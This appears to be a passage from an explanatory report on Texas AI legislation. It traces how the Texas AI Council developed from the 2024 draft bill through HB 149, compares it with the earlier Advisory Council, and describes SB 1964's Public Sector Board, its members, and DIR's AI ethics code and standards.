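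Harrison filed the bill on 5 March 2025. Open States' *HB 3808* (2025) shows that it went to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency on 26 March and lists no action after that. Capriglione chaired the committee and was already promoting a different kind of council in HB 149. But most Texas bills fail, so we can't conclude he blocked this one.

### From a 2024 draft to HB 149

The Texas AI Council began as a small part of a plan to regulate business. Capriglione's 2024 draft bill, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, would have imposed duties on companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make or contribute to important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and parole. A company using such a system would have had to assess its effects twice a year.

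The draft also proposed an eight-member council attached to the governor's office. Unlike the Advisory Council, it would have been able to adopt rules, including standards for ethical AI, and to give agencies written opinions, at their request, on whether their systems complied with Texas law.

The clearest textual link between the two councils is the draft's definition of AI, which matched HB 2060's apart from a few words. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which Capriglione filed as HB 1709 for the 2025 session, replaced that definition with one based on machine learning and statistical models.

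He replaced HB 1709 with HB 149, which AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) dates to 14 March 2025. The final law, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, has yet another definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. This definition is much broader than HB 2060's because it doesn't require a system to learn from its earlier actions.

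The council also changed from one version to the next:

| Version | Voting members | Nonvoting legislators | Power to make rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 draft | Eight: four chosen by the governor, two by the lieutenant governor, two by the speaker | None | Yes |
| HB 1709 | Eight, chosen in the same way | One senator, one representative | Yes |
| HB 149 as the House passed it | Eight, chosen in the same way | One senator, one representative | No |
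| HB 149 as enacted | Seven: three chosen by the governor, two by the lieutenant governor, two by the speaker | None | No |

On 23 April 2025 the House voted 146 to 3 for a version of the bill with a ten-member council. By 20 May a Senate committee had removed the two legislators and one of the governor's appointees, according to the Senate Research Center. The governor's appointees went from holding half of the votes to three of seven, though he kept the right to name the chair.

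The council also lost some of its investigative role. The House version would have had it investigate technology companies' influence and monitor a state testing programme, but the enacted law has it "evaluate" that influence and receive reports on the programme. The Senate approved its version 31 to 0 on 23 May, and the House accepted the changes a week later by 121 votes to 17. The act became law on 22 June.

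Both councils had seven seats, but the Texas AI Council's number does not seem to have come from HB 2060. It went from eight to ten before the Senate cut it to seven.

The sponsors' account of the bill's purpose, in a Senate Research Center statement, credits the House Select Committee on AI and witnesses who spoke to that committee and to the one on government efficiency. It doesn't mention the Advisory Council. Capriglione led the select committee and co-chaired the Advisory Council in the same year, so he may well have carried ideas from one to the other. But the documents do not support calling the Texas AI Council a continuation of the earlier body. The two had the same author, but the Texas AI Council grew out of an effort to regulate private companies.

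### What the Texas AI Council can do

HB 149 kept few of the duties that the 2024 draft would have placed on companies. It mainly bans certain deliberate abuses, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or using it to encourage suicide or crime. It also forbids public bodies to use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The attorney general enforces the bans and must give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the offender cannot fix. The council has no part in enforcement.

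The Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, Chapter 554 of the Business and Commerce Code, sets out the council's rules and lists eleven purposes, some of which are in tension. The council is supposed to ensure that AI in Texas is ethical and does not undermine public safety or individual freedoms. It must also find laws that impede innovation and recommend reforms, suggest ways for agencies to use AI more efficiently, and publish a study of the current regulations. Its other purposes include evaluating "regulatory capture", meaning undue influence by technology companies over the rules that govern them, and determining whether those companies use AI to censor competitors or users.

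Members of the Texas AI Council must live in Texas and know about at least one of seven subjects, which range from AI systems to market fairness. The law doesn't require the group to cover all seven, so every member could be a specialist in public policy, for example. HB 2060's reserved seats would have prevented that.

The council can hire an executive director and other staff, whereas the Advisory Council had no guaranteed staff. DIR provides administrative support, and the two must sign an agreement that includes how DIR recovers its costs. The council must also train state agencies and local governments in the use of AI.

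Chapter 554 forbids the council to issue binding rules or guidance, or to override an agency's operations. The chapter also does not give it access to the agencies' inventories or any right to demand information from a company. If the council suspected a company of using AI to censor users, it would have to rely on public evidence and information people volunteered.

| | Advisory Council | Texas AI Council |
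|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Four members chosen by the governor, one by the lieutenant governor and one by the speaker, plus the head of DIR or a designee | Three members of the public chosen by the governor, two by the lieutenant governor and two by the speaker |
| Chair | Two legislators as co-chairs | A member named by the governor, with a vice chair elected by the council |
| Legislators' role | Two seats and sole power to call meetings | No reserved seats |
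| Subject matter | AI that state agencies developed, used or bought | AI throughout the state, including the laws that govern it and the influence of technology companies |
| Powers | Recommendations, and the design of the agencies' inventory form | Recommendations, reports and training, but no binding rules |
| Lifespan | Ended on 1 January 2025 | No end date in Chapter 554; members serve staggered four-year terms |

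The change in the legislators' role may matter most. The Texas AI Council has no co-chairs who can file bills, so its members will have to persuade legislators who did not attend their meetings.

The council's most practical task is advising DIR on HB 149's "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which companies can test AI for up to 36 months without the licences they would normally need. DIR must consult the council in creating the programme. The council can recommend that DIR remove a participant whose system is unsafe or illegal, but DIR does not have to follow its advice. The state cannot waive HB 149's own bans for participants.

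### No known members

As of 5 December 2026, more than 11 months after the law took effect, no announcement naming a member or chair of the Texas AI Council had been found. Some of the seven seats may still be filled, because the press may not report appointments to a new advisory body. Complete lists of appointments by the governor, lieutenant governor and speaker would show whether anyone has been appointed.

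A long delay would be legal because HB 149, unlike HB 2060, sets no date for appointments. Agencies may also put off duties under the act until the legislature specifically funds those duties, under a clause that was not in the House version. DIR could therefore delay the sandbox or its support for the council, though it may use other money to go ahead. If the council has no members, DIR has nobody to consult about the sandbox.

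### SB 1964 and agencies' own AI

Parker's SB 1964 is much closer to the Advisory Council's original subject. The council's two co-chairs worked together again on the bill, with Parker carrying it in the Senate and Capriglione sponsoring it in the House. StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* (2025) calls the law an "outgrowth" of the Advisory Council. The Senate Research Center's account of Parker's aims does not mention the council, so the argument that the law grew out of it depends on the shared subject and sponsors, but that argument is still stronger than the one for HB 149.

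The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 on 28 April 2025, and the House passed an amended version 104 to 6 a month later. It took effect on 1 September. The final act, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, made the inventory a recurring duty. Agencies already had to review their technology for DIR, and that review must now list their AI systems, each system's purpose and the measures taken to reduce its risks. Local governments must review their riskiest systems and show DIR the results if it asks.

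The act calls these riskier systems "heightened scrutiny" systems. Each is specifically intended to make a "consequential decision" by itself or to be a controlling factor in one. Such a decision significantly affects a person's access to a government service. Parker told senators that by concentrating on higher-risk AI, "we preserve innovation for everyday low-risk systems".

This category fixes a weakness in HB 2060, which treated the food-aid tool as a support system even if a caseworker merely signed off on its results. Under SB 1964, the tool's score is a controlling factor if it can alter the outcome, or if the agency relies on it without "meaningful consideration by a human". A routine signature would no longer keep the tool out of the stricter category. An agency could still try to use one of the act's exceptions, for systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment.

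The definition also may not cover parole decisions or police stops, since neither is obviously a "government service". Software that rates prisoners or identifies suspects might therefore not receive heightened scrutiny, though it can affect people's liberty more than a benefits tool can. Capriglione's 2024 draft for businesses had listed parole and sentencing among its consequential decisions.

An agency or vendor that uses a heightened scrutiny system must assess its limitations and its risk of unlawful harm, but these assessments are confidential. The act also does not require agencies to publish their inventories, although a Senate committee recommended in December 2024 that there be public reports on agencies' AI. Residents get a notice when an agency uses AI to deal with the public or as a controlling factor in a consequential decision. They can also complain through the attorney general's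 website and ask DIR for an explanation.

Both laws cover when an agency must tell people that they are dealing with AI. SB 1964 excuses the agency if a reasonable person would know, but HB 149 requires it to tell consumers even when the use of AI is obvious, so a cautious agency will always tell them.

Vendors face firmer penalties than agencies do. If a vendor breaks the rules and fails to correct the problem after two notices, each allowing 30 days, the agency may void the vendor's contract. A vendor that loses more than one contract this way may be barred from state work. The attorney general can seek a court order to stop an agency's violation, but SB 1964 sets no fine for agencies.

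### The Public Sector Board

SB 1964 created the Public Sector Board, which can only advise. The Texas Legislative Council's *New, Renamed, and Abolished State Governmental Entities* (2025) traces the board to section 5 of SB 1964 and the Texas AI Council to section 4 of HB 149. Some accounts wrongly credit HB 149 with creating the board. Strategic Partnerships, for example, describes the board as part of HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, and also says incorrectly that it will regulate agencies' AI.

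The governor or his designee chooses all eight members, who serve two-year terms without pay. Six represent state agencies, including one with fewer than 150 employees, and two are members of the public with expertise in technology. Abbott named the first eight on 6 November 2025, for terms ending on 1 September 2027, according to the Office of the Texas Governor:

| Member | Post at appointment |
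|---|---|
| Heather Hall | Chief information officer, Texas Workforce Commission |
| Sylvia Hernandez Kauffman | Chief information officer, Health and Human Services Commission |
| Tina McLeod | Chief information officer, Office of the Attorney General |
| Anh Selissen | Chief information officer, TxDOT |
| Ronald Steffa | Chief financial officer, Department of Criminal Justice |
| David Bolduc | Public counsel and head of the Office of Public Insurance Counsel |
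| Jaclyn Beerens | Vice president of consulting services, CGI |
| Josh Chacona | Regional vice president of solution engineering, Snowflake |

Five of the six agencies testified to the Advisory Council in 2024, and their officials now advise the state on the same subject. They know their systems far better than an outside council could, but they also have reasons to want fewer restrictions, and the board's duties encourage this. The board must share information and resources among agencies, look for ways to reduce paperwork and speed up purchasing, and recommend eliminating rules that restrict AI innovation. Its duties under SB 1964 do not include judging how AI affects residents' rights, which was central to the Advisory Council's work.

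Bolduc is a partial exception, because his office represents consumers in insurance matters. Beerens and Chacona work for technology companies that could benefit from easier state purchasing.

### DIR's rules and the 2026 review

SB 1964 settled the Advisory Council's question about a code of ethics by requiring DIR to write one. The code had to cover human oversight, fairness and accuracy, transparency, privacy and security, ways to correct mistakes, and regular evaluation. It also had to align with the AI risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. State agencies and local governments must adopt the code, along with DIR's minimum standards for heightened scrutiny systems.

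DIR released a draft AI code of ethics in November 2025, according to Educate Texas' *November 2025 AI Policy Cheat Sheet* (2025). The draft contained seven principles. Industry Insider's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use* reports that agencies would have to document their compliance, offer redress, and train staff to check AI outputs. DIR's board adopted the code and the minimum standards in February 2026 as part of Chapter 219 of the Texas Administrative Code.

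The rules cover school districts as well as state agencies. Educate Texas' *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026) tells districts to appoint an AI risk officer, who certifies every risk assessment, and to have a way to disable any AI system immediately. Small districts may find it hard to spare someone with the expertise to do this well.

When DIR updated its board on 21 May 2026, it had received 87 applications to certify AI training programmes and approved 57, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. It had also added questions about AI to the 2026 Information Resources Deployment Review, the regular survey in which agencies describe their technology. This is the closest successor to the 2024 inventories, but it is unclear whether DIR has published any results.

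House Bill 2818, also from 2025, provided for an AI division within DIR, separate from the two appointed bodies. The 2025 laws mostly gave AI policy to DIR, an existing agency, instead of a new office. DIR now writes the ethics code and the standards, collects the inventories, and supports both appointed bodies. It also runs two sandboxes, one under HB 149 and one that SB 1964 created for public bodies and their vendors. The conflict of roles that Crawford had on the Advisory Council has therefore grown with DIR's responsibilities.

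SB 1964 requires two reports to the legislature by 30 November of each even-numbered year, so the first were due in 2026. DIR must report on the sandbox for public bodies, and the attorney general must summarise residents' complaints about AI and their outcomes.
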